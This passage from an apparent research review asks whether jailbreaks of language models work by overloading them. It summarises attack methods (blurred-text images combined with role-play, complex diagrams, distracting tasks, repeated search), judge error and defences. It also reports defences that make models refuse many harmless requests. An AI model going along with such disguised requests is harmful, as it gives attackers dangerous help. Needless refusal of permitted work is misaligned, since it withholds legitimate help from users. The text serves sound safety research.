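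Gupta and colleagues have built such a measure, although they didn't apply it to harmful requests. They computed 30 features of a model's activations while it read a prompt, and trained a small classifier on pairs of prompts that presented the same problem in low-load and high-load forms. The classifier usually scored the high-load version of a new problem higher. But the score hardly changed when the researchers made the problems themselves harder, even though accuracy fell by 16.9 points on maths and 56.6 on analogies. The score therefore can't serve as a measure of R_task, which should increase with difficulty as well as with clutter.

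The researchers also trained the classifier on four kinds of load and tested it on a fifth. They measured how often a high-load prompt scored above a low-load one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.650, but the result was close to chance when the fifth kind was a second task. If every kind of load used up the same resource, they would probably all produce a common pattern in the activations. The 30 features may not capture that pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea of a single resource.

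### Interference between harmless tasks

A second task makes models slightly worse at ordinary problems. Gupta and colleagues gave five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters the same problems with and without a second task. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Problem | No second task | Remember three words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
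| Chains of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

The largest drop in accuracy from adding a task was 6.5 points, and some of it may be due to length, since the added task often made the prompt longer. Mixing up the statements of several problems lowered accuracy by 34.4 points on maths and 31.2 on analogies, without adding a task. If a second task reduced refusals only as much as it reduced accuracy on these problems, refusals would fall by a few points, but attacks often reduce them by tens of points.

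Emura and Sugawara controlled the length of the input by giving seven models the same sentences with arithmetic between the words, and telling them either to ignore the sums or to solve them. Some sentences had implausible meanings, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under load tend to assume the plausible meaning, so the researchers calculated

gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

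and compared the gap when a model solved the sums with the gap when it ignored them. Among the human participants, the gap was 6.4 points with solving and 3.5 without, so solving the sums added 2.9 points.

For most types of sentence, solving the sums also widened the gap in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse when the sentences contained arithmetic, but having to solve it generally didn't make them do any worse. The second task itself therefore interfered in three of the seven models, and two of those three still answered nearly every question correctly. The control isn't perfect, because a model that solves the sums also writes the results before it answers. Still, this is reasonable evidence that one task can interfere with another in some models. It is unclear why GPT-4o showed the effect and GPT-4.1 didn't.

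### Requests that are hard to read

The best evidence that effort can interfere with refusals comes from Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*. They placed 770 harmful requests inside a role-play prompt, turned each one into images at nine resolutions, and tested ten models. The attacks succeeded most often at intermediate resolutions, where the text was hard to read but mostly legible. They succeeded less often at the highest resolutions, where the models read the text almost perfectly, and failed at the lowest, where the models couldn't read it. Three judge models assessed the answers, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases on which they disagreed.

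The table compares the same requests as typed text and as images at the resolution where each model did worst.

| Model | Success, typed text | Success, hard-to-read image | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
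| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% |

Images alone can't account for these differences. With clear images, the success rate was only 4.7% on Doubao and 35.1% on Qwen3-VL.

Song and colleagues' explanation, which they call "cognitive overload", is that deciphering the text takes resources away from the safety check. To look for signs of this inside a model, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful from harmless typed text, then applied the classifiers to the images. The classifiers detected harm in clear images in the early layers, but in hard-to-read images only in deeper layers. This fits the idea that deciphering can leave too few of a model's fixed number of layers for a safety check. But a model can't detect harm in words before it has recognised the words, so the delay would occur even if reading and safety checking shared no resource. Song and colleagues also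 didn't test whether earlier recognition would restore refusals.

A smaller image produces fewer tokens, so the models might have complied because they had less computation. Song and colleagues tested this by padding the hard-to-read images to the size of the clear ones. This raised the total number of tokens about tenfold on Doubao and eightfold on Qwen3-VL, but the success rates hardly changed, at 42.1% and 69.4%, so an overall shortage of computation can't be the cause. The padding didn't make the letters easier to read, though, so a bottleneck at the tokens that contain them is still possible.

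Most of the effect also depended on the role-play. Without it, making the text hard to read raised the jailbreak success rate from 3.5% to 9.2% on Doubao and from 3.1% to 11.7% on Qwen3-VL. With it, the rate rose from about 5% to 47.1% on Doubao and from 35.1% to 67.4% on Qwen3-VL. Either the role-play weakened refusals enough for the extra difficulty to overcome them, or the combination was less like anything in the models' safety training.

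Other kinds of damage to the image had uneven effects. Blurring raised the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 8.1% to 64.9%, but distortion raised it only to 17.8%, and visual noise to 12.9%. We don't know how much harder each one made the text to read, so we can't say whether the attack succeeded more often when the text was harder to read.

To rule out unfamiliarity as the explanation, the researchers plotted a model's activations in two dimensions and found that hard-to-read images overlapped with clear ones. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations. The overlap also can't show that safety training covered hard-to-read images, since a model could represent a blurred request much like a clear one without having learned to refuse it.

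### Did separate steps free capacity?

The success rate fell sharply when Song and colleagues prompted the models to transcribe the image first, then assess whether the text was harmful, and refuse if it was. On Qwen3-VL, success on the hard-to-read images fell from 67.4% to about 4%. The three models tested on 300 harmless document images never refused, and their answers became more accurate, but outputs were about twice as long.

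Song and colleagues conclude that transcription relieves the model of the effort of reading before it makes the safety check. But their prompt explicitly told the model to make the check as well as to transcribe, and they didn't test the two instructions separately.

Their own figures suggest that the explicit instruction caused part of the drop. If the steps had only made up for the difficulty of reading, the success rate on Qwen3-VL should have returned to about 35%, as with clear images, or 31%, as with typed text. Instead, it fell to 4%. Typed text needs no deciphering, so something else must have kept the model from refusing many of these requests, and the new prompt addressed that too.

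Testing transcription alone would help, but it couldn't settle whether limited capacity is the cause. If refusals returned, transcribing might have freed capacity, or it might have turned an unfamiliar kind of image into ordinary text, which safety training covers. Telling the model to check the image without transcribing it would be more informative. If the model could then read the image and refuse without writing anything first, it must have had enough capacity for both all along.

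### Complicated diagrams

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, come closest to plotting failure against load. They tested whether models would answer harmful requests presented as diagrams, and measured the complexity of a diagram as

C = E × log₂ V

where V is the number of nodes and E the number of links between them. A diagram with 8 nodes and 10 links scores 10 × 3 = 30, and one with 16 nodes and 20 links scores 20 × 4 = 80.

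| Complexity | Attack success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 43.10% |
| 20–40 | 58.21% |
| 40–60 | 94.74% |
| 60–100 | 94.35% |
| 100–200 | 96.15% |
| Over 200 | 94.21% |

The success rate jumps at a complexity of about 40 and then levels off, much as the formula in *GAMBIT* would predict. But Luo and colleagues derived the threshold from the success rates, so it isn't an independent measure of the model's capacity.

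The threshold may also have little to do with refusals. An attack counted as a success only if the answer dealt with the original request in substance. A very small diagram may leave out details that the model needs, and a vague answer would count as a failed attack even if the model hadn't refused. The researchers don't report refusals at each level of complexity. They had also revised the diagrams until they worked on a test model, so removing parts may have undone some of those revisions.

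A capacity limit does not explain the results from other models well. Cutting the diagrams from about 40 nodes to 10 or fewer lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points on four models and by 14 on GPT-5. On Claude 4 Sonnet, it raised the rate from 80% to 100%. The attack became much weaker on every model only when the diagrams had five nodes or fewer. A model that can read a large diagram, find the question in it and answer in detail also seems unlikely to have run out of capacity only for the safety check.

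The attack worked less often on smaller models, although they should presumably reach their limit sooner. It succeeded on 95% of requests with GPT-5 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 57% with the 7-billion-parameter version and 16% with Llama-3.2 11B. Luo and colleagues suggest that the small models can't analyse the diagrams deeply enough to become overloaded. This makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because it can attribute the attack's success on capable models to overload and its failure on weak ones to their lack of ability. Mismatched generalisation predicts the same pattern more simply, since a model can give a harmful answer only if it understands the request.

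The researchers found that the diagrams reduced attention to the system prompt almost to zero in the two smaller models. They take this as evidence that analysing a diagram crowds out safety. But Llama-3.2 11B also lost this attention, and the attack still failed on 84% of requests. Whether the model refused those requests or misunderstood the diagrams, the loss of attention was not enough to produce a harmful answer.

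In the later layers of both models, the diagrams formed a cluster separate from ordinary harmful requests. Luo and colleagues describe this as a region that safety training barely covers, which supports the unfamiliarity explanation. Song's team had argued for overload because their hard-to-read images did not form a separate cluster. Clustering can't be used to test the overload explanation if both patterns count as support for it.

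In a test with 20 requests, telling the models to summarise an image's purpose and check it before answering lowered attack success by only 5 to 25 points. The much larger recovery with hard-to-read text may therefore have depended on the full transcription as well as the instruction to check. This comparison is only suggestive, because the attacks and most of the models were different.

### Separating capacity from unfamiliarity

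An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying how hard the other work is while keeping the prompt's length, familiarity and type the same. For example, the question about the loaf, always in the same plain words, could come after ten additions. None of the additions would involve carrying in the easy version, as in 231 + 415, and all of them would in the hard version, as in 267 + 385. Both versions use three-digit numbers and have three-digit answers, and safety training is unlikely to have covered one but not the other.

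If the model refused less often after hard sums than after easy ones, unfamiliarity couldn't easily explain the difference. If it refused equally often after both, but less often than when the question came alone, something about being in a list of sums would be reducing refusals, regardless of how hard the sums were.

The researchers would first have to confirm that the hard sums are harder for the model, for instance by checking that it makes more mistakes on them. A capable model might need much harder problems. They would also have to keep the amount of text the model writes before the question the same, because a reasoning model would probably write more about the hard sums, and the extra text could cause the refusal dilution that *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes. Asking a harmless question in the same position would show whether the harder sums made answers worse in general.

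Tests of whether added load weakens refusals need to keep the answer format the same, because format can affect refusals without adding any work. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found a weaker refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B when the model had to answer hazardous questions with a single letter than when it refused open-ended ones. The result for Qwen3-8B pointed the same way but was only suggestive. Choosing a letter takes less writing than explaining an answer, so load probably doesn't explain the difference.

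In a second stage, researchers could change familiarity without changing difficulty by training the model to refuse harmful questions in lists of easy sums, then testing it with hard sums. If it refused as reliably with hard sums as with easy ones, a gap in training would have been the main problem. If it still refused less reliably after hard sums, that would be the first direct support for the capacity hypothesis.

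No published experiment of this kind appears to have measured refusals. Emura and Sugawara held the text constant and varied the work, but they measured comprehension. Gupta and colleagues wrote easy and hard problems in the same format, but measured only accuracy and their load score. Researchers could use either set of materials to test refusals by adding a plainly worded harmful request and counting how often the model refuses.

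## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

A challenge at Sapienza University of Rome gives some idea of how much stories and distracting tasks help when ordinary people write the prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to make Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, misbehave. The students also made some plain requests, which provide a baseline. The researchers labelled the techniques in all 1,364 conversations by hand.

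| Technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Encoding and disguised wording | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Overload and attention | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Role-play and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |

Overload and role-play both succeeded about twice as often as plain requests. But only seven plain requests succeeded, so their true success rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 13%. If role-play made no difference, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance in about one in 70 such comparisons. For overload, it would be about one in 18. Both figures overstate the evidence for a real difference, because they are calculated as if the conversations were independent, when in fact each student held about 28 of them.

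The labels also overlap. Conversations that used any technique had nearly two of these broad labels on average, and one that combined role-play with distraction counts in both rows, so neither row shows the effect of a technique by itself. Nor is the 13.1% a success rate for distracting tasks alone. The overload label also covers requests recast as mathematics or code, while prompts that set a legitimate goal beside a harmful one, which are close to distracting tasks, were labeled as conflicting goals.

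The students chose their own techniques, and the nine tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Students got the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt 48% of the time. If they used the techniques more on the easier tasks, the techniques would seem more effective than they are. Several tasks, such as extracting a hidden word, also didn't involve a harmful request in the usual sense.

Longer conversations don't seem to have worked better. Successful conversations averaged 169 words, compared with 177 for all conversations. The results support the claim that people without special tools got this model to misbehave more often when they used a technique, but they give no reason to expect the same rates on a larger or better-trained model.

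Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the attacks. They gave it the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 (65.9%), and 71 (78.0%) when its prompt included the researchers' list of techniques. With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had missed without it, but missed two it had caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%.

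Naming the techniques was much harder. GPT-5 found 22% of the broad labels on average, and 26% with the list. Researchers who want to know which technique made a jailbreak work apparently can't rely on a model like GPT-5 to do the labelling.

### Searching until something works

Automated studies often report success rates above 90%, as *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* did for its puzzle attack. They usually count a request as a success if a search finds at least one prompt that works. The Sapienza study instead counted every conversation, so each failed one lowered its success rate.

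Repeated attempts alone could account for much of the difference. At the Sapienza rates, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time with overload techniques and 73% of the time with plain requests. Automated studies also revise prompts after each failure, which should raise the rate further.

A determined attacker can also retry and revise prompts, so the high success rates are relevant to the risk a model poses. But they don't show how much of the success comes from the story or the added tasks. Measuring that would require testing plain requests with as many attempts and as much revision.

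### When the judge changes the number

A search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers as harmful. Upadhayay and colleagues could make up to 36 attempts per question. With that many attempts, the judge would flag at least one answer for about 52% of questions if its mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably lower because most refusals are easy to recognise, but the chance of a false success grows with every attempt.

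*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges that jailbreak researchers often use: HarmBench's judge, JailbreakBench's judge, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter. HarmBench's judge is a model trained for the purpose. The other five are procedures for a general-purpose model to follow, and Mu ran all five on the same model so that only the procedures would differ. JADES, for example, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each.

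On 400 answers that people had labelled, JADES matched the human label 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. A second set had 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. JADES matched the human labels on 95.2% of the 330 answers and JailbreakBench's judge on 85.5%, or about 16 and 48 mistakes respectively.

Mu measured how often the judges agreed with people, but not how often they agreed with one another. The number of mistakes each judge made limits how often two of them could have disagreed, because two yes-or-no judges disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. JADES and JailbreakBench's judge must therefore have disagreed on between 32 and 64 of the 330 answers, or 10% to 19%.

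The overall success rate changed much less. It was 22% by the human labels, and Mu's figures imply about 23% by JADES and 26% by JailbreakBench's judge. That last judge wrongly counted about 30 answers as successes, more than a third of the successes it counted, and missed about 18 real ones, so its mistakes partly cancelled out. Mistakes may not cancel out in a comparison of two attacks, because one attack may produce more of the answers that a judge gets wrong.

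The JADES team built the first set of answers and the JailMeter team built the second, so each judge may reflect its own team's definition of success. JADES did best on both sets, including the JailMeter team's.

A careless choice of judge can distort a reported success rate far more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four judges score the same 596 answers, which people had also labelled. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of the harmful answers that it flags. The last column is calculated from these figures.

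| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

The last three judges are small general models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better instructions might have raised their recall. The range from 3% to 53% shows the risk of relying on unchecked judges, but it doesn't measure the usual uncertainty in a published result.

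If researchers know a judge's precision and recall, they can correct its success rate:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Multiplying the HarmBench classifier's 53% by its precision (0.835) and dividing by its recall (0.974) gives about 45%, which matches the human labels. Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone, which works for this classifier because its recall is nearly 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, that method would leave the rate at about 8%, because it doesn't correct for the harmful answers the judge misses, which are the main problem there.

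Any correction for judge error has to use figures from the same kind of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under several attacks, and found that judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. On a sample in which half the answers were harmful, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But another judge had already called every answer in that sample harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals and made the sample hard, so the result doesn't mean that judges do no better than chance on ordinary answers.

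The judge's precision does matter for attacks that depend on many attempts. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. Studies that increase the load until a judge reports a success could overstate their success rates in the same way, though probably by less, because they make far fewer attempts.

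### The same attack under another system prompt

A success rate can also change when the attack, the model and the judge stay the same. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, define an operational state as the condition that earlier context puts a model in. A model told to be a maths teacher is in a different state from one with no role, even though its weights are identical.

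The researchers tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with three attacks and 50 harmful requests. They prepared the attack prompts with each model in its default state, then sent the same prompts again under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as openness or conscientiousness. None of the system prompts mentioned safety. Without an attack, every model refused every request, both in its default state and under all five system prompts.

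In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. The table gives the results for LAA, an attack that improves its prompts using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens.

| Model | Default state | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
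| Llama-3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

With only 50 requests, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points, and the highest of five results will tend to look high by chance. Neither fact can explain the rise on Llama-2 7B from one success to 29. Some success rates also fell sharply. With AutoDAN, an attack that refines a natural-language template, the rate on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% with one of the personalities. A fall is harder to interpret than a rise because the attack had been tuned to the default state, and an attacker who tuned it to the new state might do just as well as before.

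No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious one produced the 56-point rise on Llama-2 7B under LAA, but on the same model it added only 4 points under another attack, PAIR, and none under AutoDAN. Results also depended on the exact wording. On Llama-2 13B, LAA succeeded 6% of the time with the original description of an agreeable personality, and 18.4% on average with ten paraphrases of it.

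Everyday roles also changed the success rate. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts from a public collection on Llama-2 13B. The role of a philosophy tutor raised LAA's success rate from 14% to 64%, while the role of an engineer who makes software faster lowered it to 4%.

A short description of a personality or job in the system prompt gives the model little extra work, so load is an unlikely explanation for the resulting changes in success rates. These changes also make small differences between studies hard to interpret. If one team tests a distracting task on a model with a system prompt and another tests it without one, the system prompt alone could account for a gap of tens of percentage points.

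### Whether the answers are any use

A model that doesn't refuse may still give an attacker nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the answers they got were vague or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, one of the six judges that Mu later tested, to measure usefulness as well as refusal. It scores an answer by

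score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Suppose the bread model agrees to help and confidently explains that one should mix the ingredients and bake them until done. It might score 0.75 for being convincing but 0 for being specific, so its total would be 0.375. A judge that only looks for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

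To check the score, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 jailbreaks. Judging by stock refusal phrases overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. Judging by these phrases also tended to rank the 17 jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ratings (1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse). This is a serious problem for the comparison of high and low load by Huang and colleagues, and for other experiments that detect refusals this way.

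Ratings of harmful answers have a further weakness. It takes expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work, and the raters can't see how well the model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse subjects with known answers, much like the bread model. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about maths or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked whether the answers were correct. They defined

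jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight attacks. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the text around a question, often adding role-play or a fictional scenario. Under this attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost about 91% of its accuracy on school maths problems and got only about 8% of the answers right. Many-shot jailbreaking, which put up to 200 invented examples before the question, barely reduced accuracy. The amount of added text is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack damages the answers. The researchers told PAIR's rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but if it sometimes changed the question anyway, lost information could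 explain some of the errors.

Attacks with similar success rates could reduce the accuracy of a model's answers by very different amounts. The researchers reworded maths problems to be about dangerous subjects so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training would lead it to refuse them. PAIR and a related attack both got answers more than 99% of the time, but those answers were up to 26% less accurate than answers to the same problems reworded with unicorns and potions. This comparison helps rule out the strange wording as the cause of the drop.

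None of these attacks placed a question among unrelated tasks, so it is still unknown how much distracting tasks worsen the answers a jailbreak obtains. The effect could be large, because added tasks considerably worsened answers to ordinary questions in the experiments by Upadhayay and colleagues.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

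Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the stronger models were better at decoding. The others, which included role-play and false instructions, reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model except Haiku. One of these combined harmless distracting questions with other tricks, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of distraction.

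This seems to conflict with the results of Nikolić and colleagues, who found about the same tax on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. But the two teams used mostly different jailbreaks, and only Zhu and colleagues picked the best of ten ways of asking. PAIR, which had the highest tax in the earlier study, was not among the 28 jailbreaks in the later one.

Accuracy fell further when a jailbreak added more text. The rank correlation between added tokens and lost accuracy was 0.69 overall and 0.72 among the jailbreaks without ciphers. Longer jailbreaks also tended to combine more tricks, so the extra text may not have caused the loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that complicated jailbreaks compete for the capacity a model needs for reasoning, but say they didn't test this. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, as we would expect if they were right,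 but the evidence comes from only five sets of questions.

Opus 4.6 still answered almost as well as usual under these jailbreaks, so if it also dropped its refusals, a general shortage of capacity is very unlikely to be the reason. The jailbreaks may impair performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance on a multi-step task by 40% on average.

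The study can't settle this because it used harmless questions, which the models had no reason to refuse. It therefore gives no success rate for harmful requests placed in a story or among other tasks. Zhu and colleagues did test harmful biology requests against the filter that Anthropic places around Opus 4.6 and two older models. The filter caught most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, but that result doesn't measure how often the models themselves refuse.

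Other results on recent models also don't show how often a leading model from 2026 answers a harmful request because of a fictional setting or a distracting task. Mia and colleagues tested a very small model, and their average over nine jailbreaks doesn't show the success rate of either technique. The tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra didn't involve jailbreaks.

Success rates measured on older models are a poor guide to how well these jailbreaks work on newer ones. Developers may have trained newer models to resist the published prompts. But more capable models are also better at following complicated instructions and at answering well under a jailbreak, so new prompts of the same kind could be more useful to an attacker.

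## Defences and what they cost

If a story or a list of tasks works by hiding a harmful request, extracting the request should restore the refusal. If it works because safety training has a gap, more training should close the gap. A filter that checks only the answer should help in either case, because it doesn't depend on the model refusing.

### Judging the request by itself

Suppose a user sends the bread model the story of the old baker, and a separate step first works out what the user wants to know and returns "how to bake a loaf". The model then judges that question without the story, and refuses. If a prompt contains ten addition problems, a request for a list of towns and the question about bread, the step should return twelve short requests. The model could then do eleven and decline the one about bread.

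*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a language model, guided by a few worked examples, reduces the prompt to one core question. The protected model then writes two answers, one to the core question alone and one to the full prompt with the core question repeated before and after it. If either answer is a refusal or looks harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the second answer, which draws on the full context.

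On Vicuna 7B, this defence cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%. Paraphrasing the prompt, or reminding the model to behave responsibly, left the rate at 100%. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so the 100% may be too high, but the 2% means the system refused almost every time. Answers to 500 ordinary instructions stayed about as good as before. Both models in the test date from 2023.

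The result doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations. All three predict that extracting the question will restore refusals, because a bare question gets all of the model's attention, resembles the plain requests in safety training, and leaves no other work to do. The same is true of the prompt that had models transcribe a hard-to-read image before judging it.

Reducing a prompt to one question is also better suited to stories than to distracting tasks. If a prompt contains ten sums and a question about bread, the extractor might return one of the sums instead of the question. Hu and colleagues tested four jailbreaks, none of which placed a request among unrelated tasks.

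### When extraction fails

In fiction, the core request isn't always clear. A novelist who wants a scene in which an apprentice burns a loaf doesn't need a recipe, but an extractor might reduce the prompt to "how to bake a loaf" and cause a needless refusal. It might also summarise the old baker's lesson as "write a scene in a bakery" and miss the request for a recipe.

The extractor also has to read the attacker's text, which may mislead it as it would have misled the model. Intention Analysis, an earlier defence, asks the protected model to state the user's intention before answering. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compares this with training the model to do so. The table gives attack success rates. DeepInception uses fixed wording, while PAIR and the adaptive attack search for wording that works.

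| Model | Jailbreak | No defence | Intention Analysis | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| | Adaptive attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepInception | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| | Adaptive attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
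| | Adaptive attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Intention Analysis had a perfect score against DeepInception, but it gave Qwen2.5 almost no protection against an attacker who kept searching. When the models wrote out the intention behind a request, they often missed the hidden harm and then answered in the tone the attack had set. The real rates of harmful help may be higher throughout the table, because an answer counted only if the judge rated its harmfulness 10 out of 10.

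Yeo and colleagues used just 100 disguised harmful requests for training. They gave a second model the plain version of each request, and it wrote out the intention behind the disguise and a safe reply. For every harmful request, they added five harmless instructions (ten for GPT-4.1 mini), also with their intentions written out, so that the trained models wouldn't learn to follow every stated intention with a refusal.

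They also tried ordinary safety training on plain harmful requests. On Llama-3.1, it lowered DeepInception's success rate only from 49% to 37%, while PAIR's rose from 88% to 98%. Learning to refuse plain requests evidently didn't carry over to disguised ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The successful version added both disguised requests and stated intentions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reasoning about intent rather than from seeing disguised requests.

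In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of known attacks in eight ways. With Intention Analysis in place, 12.6% of the original attacks succeeded, compared with 25.4% of the altered ones. The defence also wrongly refused 34.9% of harmless queries. Some of these queries were ordinary requests disguised in much the same way as the attacks, so the test comes closer than most to measuring how often the defence would wrongly refuse people who write fiction.

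Their own defence describes the technique a prompt uses rather than what it requests. It compares this description with stored descriptions of known attacks, and a language model uses the closest matches to judge whether the prompt is an attack. The defence let through 5.8% of the original attacks and 5.7% of the variants, and refused only 2.2% of the harmless queries. But the variants came from the same attacks as the stored descriptions, so the test doesn't show how the defence would handle a new technique.

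### Adjusting attention heads

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair one weakness inside the model, its vulnerability to harmful requests put in the past tense so that they sound like questions about history. This rewording adds no scenario and almost no load, so it is a fairly clean case of a gap in safety training.

Researchers first compared requests that the model refused in both tenses with requests that it refused only in the present tense. The comparison pointed to a small set of attention heads involved in the failures to refuse. Switching these heads off in Llama-3.1 8B lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads changed it by only a percentage point or two.

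The researchers then replaced the off switch with a finer adjustment. If h is the list of numbers that a head outputs, they trained a list of multipliers s and computed

h′ = s ⊙ h

where ⊙ means multiplying the matching entries. If h is (4, 2) and s is (0.5, 1), the adjusted output is (2, 2). Attention sharpening changes where a head looks, whereas this changes what the head passes on. With the multipliers in place, the researchers trained the whole model to refuse, so that it would learn to do so without relying on the faulty heads. They then removed the multipliers, and the finished model needs no extra computation.

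| Model | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The models kept their knowledge but became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Park and colleagues' method keeps such refusals low only in comparison with harsher alternatives, though they describe it as minimising them. One of these alternatives, ordinary training with a large share of refusals, made Qwen2.5 refuse 98.5% of the harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so refusals in everyday use would rise less than in the table.

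The repaired Llama model also resisted jailbreaks that the training hadn't targeted. GCG's success rate, for example, fell from 15% to 1%. The model may have learned a more general way to refuse, or it may just refuse more of everything, since it refuses two thirds of tricky harmless prompts. The past-tense results have a weakness too, since the researchers used JailbreakBench's requests both to train the multipliers and to measure the attack.

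The study didn't test virtual scenarios or distracting tasks. To apply the method to them, someone would have to find a small set of heads responsible for those failures, and such a set may not exist. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the weakness being localised in this way.

### Monitoring the activations

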